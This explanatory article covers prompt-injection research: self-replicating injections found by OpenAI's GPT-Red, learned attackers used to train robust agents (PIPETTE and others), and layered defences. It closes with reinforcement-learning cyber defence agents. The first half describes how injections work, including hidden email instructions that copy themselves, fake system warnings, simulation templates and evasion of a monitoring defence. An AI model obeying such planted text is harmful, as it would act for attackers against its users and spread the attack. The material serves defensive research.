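In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email. The assistant does both, so its reply carries the same hidden text to whoever reads it next. In another, a dataset contains a fake system warning that leads the agent to delete the report it is writing and copy the attack into a file. A third attack leads an agent through a series of Slack messages, each of which seems relevant, until the agent is working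 for the attacker and forwards the injection.

The vulnerable model was based on GPT-5.4 mini in the first two examples and was GPT-5.5 in the third. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. The company has added self-replication to the goals it uses in training and expects future models to resist it better.

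A low success rate offers less protection against prompt injections that replicate themselves. An ordinary injection harms one user at a time, but a self-replicating one keeps spreading if each compromised agent passes it on to at least one other on average. At a success rate of 3.77%, about 27 agents would have to read each compromised agent's output for the injection to keep spreading. Few private emails have that many readers, but a busy Slack channel or a shared file easily could. This calculation is only illustrative, because OpenAI measured that rate on goals other than self-replication.

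Cross reports that outside commentators advise businesses to limit which agents can write or send anything. This safeguard doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. An agent that can read email but has no tool for sending messages or saving files can't pass on a prompt injection by itself, even if it follows every instruction it reads.

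## Does a stronger attacker in training produce a stronger defender?

OpenAI built GPT-Red on the assumption that whatever breaks today's model is good training material for the next one. The full argument for hardening models this way has four premises:

- A trained attacker finds more failures than people do.
- Those failures cover the strategies that real attackers use.
- A model can learn to resist them without becoming less useful.
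- A model that resists them also resists attacks it has never met.

If all four are true, a developer can make a model more robust by putting more resources into the attacker. But each can be false independently of the others. For example, an attacker could find ten thousand failures that all depend on one trick, or a model could resist every known injection by refusing to read email.

### Trained attackers compared with people

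The best evidence that a trained attacker can outdo people is OpenAI's test on GPT-5.1, in which GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios and people broke 13%. The scenarios imitate a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, give the user no sign of it in its reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

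GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and faced fewer attempts than any other model. If OpenAI's figure of 13% comes from those attempts, people would probably have broken more scenarios with more time.

An earlier comparison had the opposite result. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 people and compared them with an automated search on some of the same defences. Together, the participants broke every scenario, while the search broke 69%. The scoring favoured the participants because one success by anyone counted for the whole group. The search was also a genetic algorithm, which rewrites its best attempts on each task, whereas GPT-Red learned from a very large number of tasks before it attacked GPT-5.1.

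A trained attacker can outperform human testers, but the only clear evidence so far comes from one very expensive attacker tested against one model. Nasr and colleagues still recommend using human testers alongside automated ones.

### More successful attacks, weaker agents

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether the attacker that finds more failures also supplies better training data. They compared two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both are language models trained with GRPO, which gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so both must handle such groups.

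RL-Hammer trains an attacker against two targets at once, a main one and an easier one. *Heads of Security* (2026) uses RL-Hammer to test a defence, and gives the attacker eight attempts per goal. If the attacker beats the easier target 30% of the time, 94% of these groups of eight attempts will include at least one success against that target. *PISmith* (2026) instead keeps the attacker experimenting by rewarding unpredictable word choices, and adjusts how much weight successes get.

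He and colleagues ran both attackers for 250 training steps against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attackers worked on 560 pairs of tasks, each made up of a user's task and the task the injection tries to substitute. Every successful injection went into the defender's training set.

The researchers then trained the models on each set in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the agent to take the same actions on attacked material that the original model took on clean material. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the agent choose its own actions and gives a reward of 1 only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

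Finally, they attacked each agent on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo with three methods it had not trained on. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers between messages. TAP grows a tree of rewritten injections and drops the unpromising branches. The third is the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues. The lower four rows of the table give the highest attack success rate among the three methods, and the last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

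| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks broken, Qwen3-4B | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Training tasks broken, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Qwen3-4B after RL | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after RL | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many of Qwen3-4B's training tasks as RL-Hammer's did, yet the agent trained with RL on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings.

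The differences amount to only a few tasks. As Zorz notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. If the two agents were equally robust, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker that breaks twice as many tasks doesn't necessarily produce a better defender, but only weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse training material than RL-Hammer's.

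### Thousands of copies of one trick

He and colleagues blame mode collapse, the repeated use of a few strategies, which self-play reduced in Self-RedTeam's attacker. An attacker might, for example, discover that agents obey an injection saying the user's task is already finished, and then use it on every task it can. Training on these attacks may teach the agent little beyond distrusting that claim.

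Both attackers have safeguards against repetition, but these measure wording. RL-Hammer can earn a bonus for injections that share few phrases or have different embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Its creators reported that the attacker collected this bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's bonus for unpredictable words shrinks once the attacker starts to succeed, so the attacker has less incentive to explore once it has found an injection it can repeat.

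Human attackers also repeat attacks that work. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the competition's successful attacks by similarity, and the largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all submitted by one participant. The participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation, such as a "holodeck", and offered it a fake control panel. This template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Repetition is less of a problem in a crowd because other participants try different attacks.

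### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker earns extra for strategies it has not used before. To recognise them, it keeps a dictionary of known strategies, built as follows:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. An algorithm finds 32 basic vectors from which it can approximately rebuild every explanation, using only a few for each.
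4. A language model names and describes the strategy behind each basic vector.

The third step is called sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the basic vectors and Γ holds the weights, the algorithm minimises

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in Γ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most weights to zero, so each explanation uses few strategies. An attacker can combine several strategies in one injection, for example by stating that the user's task is complete and then listing the attacker's task as the next to-do item.

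For a new injection, the program looks up the strategies that best reconstruct its explanation, and a grader model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they account for it. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the explainability score, ES. The attacker's coverage reward is

S × (1 − ES),

where S is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't. A reworded old trick has an ES near 1 and earns almost nothing. Multiplying by S stops the attacker from earning the reward with novel gibberish.

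The coverage reward also gives a signal when ordinary GRPO has none. Suppose four injections all succeed, but three repeat known strategies (ES of 1) and the fourth is half new (ES of 0.5). The success rewards are all 1, so their advantages are zero. The coverage rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, which normalise to about −0.58 for each repeat and +1.73 for the fourth injection. PIPETTE normalises each kind of reward separately and gives coverage half the weight of success, so the combined advantages are about −0.29 and +0.87 before a final rescaling.

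The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the old strategies in it. The attacker therefore stops benefiting from a new strategy after using it for a while, and doesn't benefit from returning to an old one.

He and colleagues also used the score to check their diagnosis. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes and measured how well these explained ChatInject's injections, which none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B.

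Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. But PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most training tasks and collected the most injections, so these results alone would fit the view that a stronger attacker produces a stronger defender. The number of injections probably doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-4B, at least under RL. That agent was weaker when trained on PISmith's 7,132 injections than on RL-Hammer's 4,282, but much stronger when trained on PIPETTE's 8,299, which is only slightly more than PISmith's total. A cleaner test would train on equal numbers of injections from each attacker. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that low coverage is the only cause, and that nobody has checked the grader's scores against human judgement.

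ChatInject is also only one published attack, and the competition collected a wider range of human attempts. Dziemian and colleagues sorted these into 27 strategies, of which fake chains of thought had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. GPT-Red found that strategy without copying it from people, so learned and human attacks overlap. But the most successful strategies were mostly different for agents using software tools, writing code and operating a computer. An attacker trained only on email tasks could therefore explore email attacks thoroughly and still miss most of what works against a coding agent.

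### Keeping the agent useful

Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. He et al. measured it on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks before and after training.

| Attacks used | Training method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| RL-Hammer | SFT | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| RL-Hammer | RL | 54.64% | 29.90% |
| PISmith | SFT | 53.61% | 16.49% |
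| PISmith | RL | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| PIPETTE | SFT | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| PIPETTE | RL | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| PIPETTE | PIPETTE's own | 64.95% | 41.24% |

SFT produced the agents that were hardest to hijack, but they were also the least useful in nearly every comparison. The two results are probably connected, because an agent that fails to finish most ordinary tasks will seldom finish the attacker's task either. After SFT on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed fewer than one in six ordinary tasks.

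RL usually does less damage because the agent gets feedback on its own actions. But that feedback is a single number for a whole run, which doesn't identify the step that was the mistake.

PIPETTE also trains the defender to check, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains instructions or tries to change the task, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. A judge model rewards the defender for making these checks.

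The other addition is a reward for each token, which uses the fact that the developer knows where the injection is. After the agent has acted, the program asks the same model how likely each token would have been with a hint in front of it. One hint quotes the injection and tells the agent to ignore it, and the other quotes it and tells the agent to obey. The token's reward is

log( probability with the safe hint / probability with the unsafe hint ).

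If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the safe hint and 0.1 with the unsafe one, its reward is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.79. The program subtracts the batch average, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage for the whole run. If the batch average is zero, this token's advantage rises by about 0.18. An agent can therefore get credit for the steps where it kept to the user's task even if the run failed. Both hints quote the injection in the same format, so the format's effects should mostly cancel out.

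He et al. tested these additions one at a time on Qwen3-4B, using ChatInject. The attack success rate was 46.19% for the untrained model and 3.57% after RL alone. Adding the two questions lowered it to 2.38%, and then adding the token rewards lowered it to 1.43%. The additions had a larger effect on usefulness. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 45.48% with RL alone to 56.90% with the questions and 58.10% with both additions.

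PIPETTE's agents appear to gain benign utility, but the difference between 64.95% and 61.86% is only three tasks out of 97 (63 versus 60), and on Llama-3.1-8B the gain is a single task. Two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, each completed one fewer task with PIPETTE. These results suggest that training need not make an agent less useful on clean tasks. Under attack, however, the most capable model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 97.5% of user tasks under both adaptive searches before training, and 87.5% to 90% afterwards.

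### Resistance to attacks the model has never met

Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had trained the model on attacks collected or generated in advance. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one of these, Meta-SecAlign, while the genetic search succeeded 96% of the time. An attacker trained with GRPO beat the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, in every case. Many of its successful injections were written to look like messages from the system.

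Nasr and colleagues argue from experience with image classifiers that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They say training has given real robustness only when it keeps searching for new attacks against the current model. Even then, the protection covers only the kinds of attack the search can produce. GPT-Red's self-play searches against the current model, but PIPETTE's attacker works only against the original one, and the defender then trains on the finished collection of attacks.

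PIPETTE nevertheless did well against searches that adapted to the hardened agent. Each search had about 250 attempts per task pair. The table shows the share of the 40 pairs on which the search succeeded, along with benign utility. SecOPD is another training-based defence, and GPT-OSS-20B has already been trained to follow OpenAI's instruction hierarchy.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search | Benign utility |
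|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% | 50.52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% | 49.48% |

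The results for the two larger models are the most informative, because the searches easily found attacks that worked on them before training. Llama-3.1-8B resisted most attacks even without a defence, probably because it often fails at tasks of any kind.

The Meta-SecAlign result suggests that the attack success rates throughout the table may be lower than a stronger attacker would achieve. The genetic search succeeded on 12.5% of task pairs in this test, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with the same type of search. The two tests used different tasks and may have used different versions of the model, but the gap may also reflect the small attacker model that He and colleagues used, which had 4 billion parameters. PIPETTE might do much worse against an attacker with more resources.

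The searches also didn't use any knowledge of PIPETTE's method, although its threat model assumes that the attacker has it. Such knowledge can make attacks more successful. Nasr and colleagues broke the defence MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of it and 95% of the time with full knowledge. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request to summarise the same material, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The informed attacker added a note telling the agent to behave harmlessly if it was only summarising. An attacker who knew PIPETTE's two questions could try to make the injected task look like a necessary step in the user's task, which already works against other defences.

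He and colleagues also did not train a new attacker against the finished agent, the kind of test that exposed KataGo's weaknesses. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes a suitable attacker, which learns to add text that triggers the injected task without disrupting the user's task. He and colleagues suspect that a second round of training with PIPETTE's own attacker would be hard to start, because even 250 attempts now rarely succeed. That would mean the hardened agent takes a lot of effort to attack, but it would not prove the agent robust, just as PISmith's failure to learn in the tests in *RAISED* did not prove robustness.

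The competition results give another reason to attack the hardened model as well as the original. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Only 44 of these had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks collected from a weak model are therefore poor preparation for the attacks that break a strong one.

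### Repeated attempts and current models

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At GPT-Red's success rate of about 3.8% against GPT-5.6, that chance would be 50% after 18 attempts and 98% after 100.

Real attempts are not independent, and results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often attacks on the model succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, as measured by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column below assumes that attacks never succeed in 37% of the test cases and that each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success.

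| Attempts | Measured | Independent attempts | 37% of cases immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The assumption is fitted to the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests it, and other mixtures of easy and hard cases would fit too. But the assumption shows why the simple formula overestimates the danger for some cases and underestimates it for others. Repeated attempts never succeed against an immune case, while a series of ten succeeds 54% of the time against a vulnerable one. An attacker who knows which cases are vulnerable can concentrate on them.

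The competition shows the same unevenness. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, of which 0.5% succeeded. If the successes had been spread evenly and independently over the 37 scenarios, people would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke only 35%.

Attempts can also become more effective as attackers learn. For several models in the competition, successes came faster after someone found a template that worked widely. In a real attack, the defender may adapt too, for example by blocking a sender after the first few suspicious emails.

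Newer models resist indirect prompt injections far better. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for these attacks.

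Attack success depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

These results predate Fable 5.2, and a new release is not always more robust than the last. OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 and adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On known injections through connected services, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, VentureBeat reports. That score measures resistance to attacks OpenAI already knew, while Anthropic's tests use an attacker that adapts, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable. Within Google's Gemini family, the successful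 attacks collected in the competition worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, though the competition predates Gemini 4.

The trend suggests that developers can train models to resist unfamiliar injections, but it doesn't show how much learned attackers contributed. The models also differ in size, data and general ability.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A system that has withstood many attacks may still fail against one nobody has tried. Willison (2026), the developer who first identified prompt injection as a vulnerability, discusses an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were a random sample, the true success rate would be below 0.05% with 95% confidence, but attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

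Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model has no firm internal boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never go away completely. The centre advises designing systems to limit the harm when an injection succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the attacks that worked across many models.

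CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, splits the agent into two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. If the user asks the agent to pay a plumber's invoice, the plan might be to open the invoice, extract the amount and pay the plumber. An instruction in the invoice to forward the user's emails has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the model that reads the instruction can't add one. This design makes the agent less flexible, because a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" can't become a fixed plan until something has read the email.

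He et al. tested CaMeL on Qwen3-4B with five static attacks. On average, 1.71% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 0.48% against PIPETTE. Under attack, CaMeL completed 37% of users' tasks, while PIPETTE completed 58%. Both results seem to favour training, but trained defences look best against static attacks. The researchers ran their adaptive searches only against trained models, not against CaMeL. Clever wording should help an attacker less against CaMeL, because its main protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack.

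A developer can combine the two by adding safeguards around a trained model. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone. None succeeded across 129 scenarios with two further layers, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, even for attacks of the same kind.

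The layers' failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. In that case, a model that misses 3.7% of injections and a scanner that misses 10% would together miss 0.37%. But an attacker can search for text that beats both at once. Nasr and colleagues did this against three of the four scanners they tested, with success rates above 90%.

Fixed limits on actions combine more reliably with training, because each provides protection the other can't. If the agent has no way to send money to a new recipient, an injection that fools the model still can't make it send money to an attacker's account that isn't already a recipient. Training protects tasks that these limits don't cover, such as writing summaries. It also makes it safer to restore some of the flexibility that CaMeL removes.

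## Agents that defend computer networks

Reinforcement learning can also train agents to defend networks. In autonomous cyber defence, software agents choose and carry out defensive actions on a network without a human ordering each one.

An autonomous defender decides whether to disconnect a machine, kill a process or reinstall the system, whereas an intrusion detector only raises an alert and leaves those decisions to someone else. Each decision changes what the intruder can do next.

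It also differs from scripted response, which many organisations already use. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes playbooks that automatically isolate or reinstall a machine as soon as a particular alert appears. A playbook responds to the same alert in the same way every time, whereas a trained policy can take into account what is happening on other machines and what the response would interrupt.

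*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to describe the usual research set-up. A blue agent defends a simulated network against one or more red agents, which attack it using fixed strategies. Some simulators add green agents that behave like ordinary users. The blue agent trains in a simulator because it learns from its mistakes, which would do real damage on a working network.

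### The CAGE 2 network

The most widely used simulations come from the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that run on an open-source simulator called CybORG. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group presented the first challenge at a workshop in 2021.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE 2 in detail. The defender protects a factory's network of 13 hosts, split into three subnets. The first has five user computers. The second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run. Firewalls force an attacker to pass through the middle subnet. The attacker starts every episode in control of one user computer, and the defender can't take that computer back.

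The attacker advances by finding the hosts in a subnet, scanning one for services, exploiting a service to gain user access, and escalating to root access, which gives it full control of the host. Once it has root access on the operational server, it can disrupt the factory.

The defender sees four bits for each host. Two show whether it has noticed a scan or an exploit there, and two show what access the attacker appears to have. At each step it can sleep, monitor the whole network, or apply one of 11 actions to one of the 13 hosts, which gives 145 choices:

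- Analyse inspects the host closely.
- Remove expels an attacker who has user access, but fails against root access.
- Restore returns the host to a clean state and works even against root access, but it interrupts the host's work.
- The other eight actions each place a different decoy, a fake service. A decoy takes one step to place and usually wastes at least two of the attacker's.

The reward for each step is

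The defender's reward falls by 0.1 for each host under the attacker's root control (not counting the attacker's first host), by 1 for each server under root control, by 1 if the defender restores a host, and by 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server.

The best possible score is therefore zero. The attacker follows one of three scripts. B-line and Meander are the two used in MiniCAGE. B-line has the network layout from the start and heads straight for the operational server, while Meander has to explore and takes over each subnet before moving on. The third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender overreacts.

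### A five-step episode

In this illustrative episode, the attacker is trying to take over an enterprise server and moves first in each step.

| Step | Attacker | Defender | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scans the server for services | Places a decoy on the server | 0 |
| 2 | Attacks the decoy and gains nothing | Monitors the network | 0 |
| 3 | Exploits a real service and gains user access | Analyses a different host | 0 |
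| 4 | Escalates to root access | Tries Remove, which fails | −1 |
| 5 | Looks for hosts in the operational subnet | Restores the server | −1 |

CAGE adds up rewards without discounting, so the score is −2. The defender had a warning in step 2, when the attacker touched the decoy. Using Remove on the server in step 3 would have ended the intrusion without a penalty, and restoring it in step 4 would have carried a penalty of only 1. If the defender never responded, the attacker could eventually disrupt the operational server at every step. The penalty would then be at least 12 per step, with 10 for the disruption and 1 for each of the two servers under root control.

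The reward in step 3 is 0 whether the defender chooses well or badly, and the choice affects only later rewards. PPO's value function helps because it learns to assign a low value to states where an intruder is on a server, even before any penalty arrives.

### Single policies and specialists

The simplest defender is a single PPO policy. In the typical settings given in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), the policy and value networks each have two hidden layers of 256 units and train for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that in the CAGE organisers' baseline results, a PPO agent clearly beat a script that only restores hosts, an agent that acts at random and one that does nothing.

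A single policy has to compromise between attackers. Kiely and colleagues found that a defender trained against one scripted attacker is weak against the others, while a defender trained against all of them does worse against each than one trained only against that attacker.

Hierarchical defenders are designed to avoid this compromise. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, trained one specialist against B-line and another against Meander, then added a controller to choose between them. They found that Meander, unlike B-line, scans two different hosts within the first four steps. A controller using only this rule identified the attacker in all 1,000 test episodes. So did a controller that learned which attacker goes with each sequence of four observations. An earlier controller, trained with PPO, recognised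 B-line 77% of the time after four steps and never recognised Meander.

The complete defender with the learned controller scored −13.0 against B-line and −17.6 against Meander over 100 steps, compared with −18.5 and −47.6 for the earlier design. Most of the gain came from better specialists, which scored −13.1 and −21.2 even with the old controller. The controller still has to choose the right specialist, because the B-line specialist averaged −270 when it faced Meander.

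The CAGE 2 competition entries also show the advantage of specialists. The table gives the midpoints of the confidence intervals that Kiely and colleagues report for 100-step episodes. An ensemble is a group of policies that vote on each action.

| Entry | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical PPO with hand-written rules | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Ensemble of PPO ensembles | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| Single PPO policy | −17.2 | −22.9 |
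| Another hierarchical PPO | −17.4 | −57.7 |
| Ensemble of deep Q-networks | −24.0 | −67.9 |

Design type matters less than the class averages suggest, since one hierarchical entry did much worse against Meander than a plain PPO policy. The two best entries also used very different strategies. The hierarchical one mostly analysed hosts and removed the attacker before it could escalate, while the ensemble relied on decoys. Some of these preferences may come from errors in the simulator. *CybORG++* (2024) found that the original code mixed up several decoys, for example by treating one for the Vsftpd service as one for Apache.

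### Five defenders on a changing network

CAGE 4 replaces the single defender with a team of five, each responsible for part of a larger network. Episodes last 500 steps. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes a layout with a headquarters, a contractor's network where the attacker starts, and two deployed networks, each with a restricted and an operational zone. Simulated users work on every host, and occasionally one falls for a phishing message and gives the attacker a new foothold.

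In the challenge's official repository, *cage challenge 4*, rewards depend on what these users are doing, so a team that stops the attacker by blocking everyone's connections still loses points. Each episode has several mission phases, and the most important zones and the allowed connections change from phase to phase.

The layout also changes between episodes. Each subnet has one to six servers and three to ten user computers, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). An ordinary neural network can't handle this directly, because an input of 52 bits and an output of 145 actions fit only a computer network with 13 hosts.

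KEEP, the graph-based defender in that paper, treats hosts as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It applies the same learned function to every node, using information from neighbouring nodes, to score each action on that host. With the same weights, it produces 13 scores for Restore on a 13-host network and 40 on a 40-host network. Entity-based policies similarly treat the hosts as a list of any length, which they process with a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

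KEEP came fifth in the competition and was the best entry that didn't use hand-written heuristics. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) attributes the heuristics' lead to knowledge that the trained agents didn't learn reliably, such as which actions are valid, which events to ignore, what traffic each phase permits, and when to restore a host instead of just removing the attacker. CAGE 4 is evidence that graph policies work on networks of varying size, and that expert rules beat the reinforcement learning of the time.

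### What goes into a CAGE 4 score

A later hierarchical team of agents, H-MARL Expert, scored −129.5, compared with KEEP's −193.7. Rice and colleagues closely reproduced both results, then investigated where the agents lost points.

Much of the difference comes from a one-point penalty that the simulator applies every time a defender orders a Restore. The challenge's published reward tables omit this penalty, which accounts for 41% of KEEP's total loss. When both teams played the same 100 episodes, H-MARL led by 50.9 points, and 40.3 of those points came from ordering fewer Restores. Ordering fewer is a real advantage if each Restore takes a machine out of service, but everything else the score measures, including lost work and disrupted services, accounts for only about 10 points of the lead.

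The penalty for Restores also applies to orders sent at the wrong time. In CAGE 4, a Restore takes five steps and a Remove takes three. If a policy sends an order to an agent that is still busy, the simulator silently discards the order but still deducts a point if it was a Restore. Both teams' software checks whether the agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in KEEP, KEEP's score fell by 99.6 points, nearly all of it from penalties for Restores that never happened.

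Small differences on the leaderboard mean very little. KEEP chooses its actions with some randomness, and runs of the same policy on the same 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries were only 4.65 points apart. Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training code and retrained it three times from different random seeds, and the scores ranged from −190 to −317. The score of a single published policy is therefore weak evidence of how well its training method usually works.

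### Stopping simulated attacks at PNNL

Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) measured success more directly, by counting the attacks the defender stopped. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties* (2023), they built their own simulator, with attackers at three levels of skill and persistence. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity takes a leap forward with AI tools and techniques*, the attackers used 15 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real intruders do, and the defender had 23 countermeasures. The attacker won if it reached the last stage, stealing data from the system.

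The researchers trained defenders with DQN and three actor-critic methods, then tested them on attacks they had not met in training. DQN did best.

| Attacker | Stopped by midway | Stopped by the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Least sophisticated | 79% | 93% |
| Moderately sophisticated | 82% | 95% |
| Most sophisticated | 57% | 84% |

The reported baselines are three other learning algorithms, which did far worse than DQN against the most sophisticated attacker. That comparison helps in choosing an algorithm, but it doesn't show how much better DQN is than a playbook. The percentages are for single attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying. Arnab Bhattacharya, one of the researchers, said AI was "nowhere near the stage" of replacing human analysts.

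### The British defence programme

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded a broader effort, the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. By 2024 the programme had run 20 projects on its more mature ideas, and six of them illustrate the results well.

| Project | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO defender against a denial-of-service attack | Random agent, and rules by an expert with over ten years' experience | Beat the random agent in every case and the rules in about half |
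| Defenders for a convoy of self-driving military vehicles | Random agents | Did better in the attacks tested |
| Team of defenders for a ship's control systems | Single defender | Team found winning strategies over 95% of the time with a quarter of alerts missing, while single defenders rarely won |
| Assistant that responds to incidents in the field | A human defender's likely actions | Comparable responses to a real attack |
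| Defenders trained alongside learning attackers | Defenders trained on fewer networks | Did better on unfamiliar networks |
| Learning attacker | The same attacker before training | Reached its target, with fewer wasted actions |

In that project, PPO beat the expert's rules in half the cases, so the two were roughly even. The stronger argument for PPO was how easily it adapted. When the researchers gave the defender more actions to choose from, retraining soon brought it close to perfect performance, whereas rewriting the rules would have taken too much work. The PPO agent also handled an accidental fault in the network's configuration that the rules didn't cover.

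The ship project suggests that teams can outperform single agents because their members specialise. Without being assigned roles, one defender came to focus on containing infections and another on clearing them. The defenders could still learn successful policies when their actions worked only half the time.

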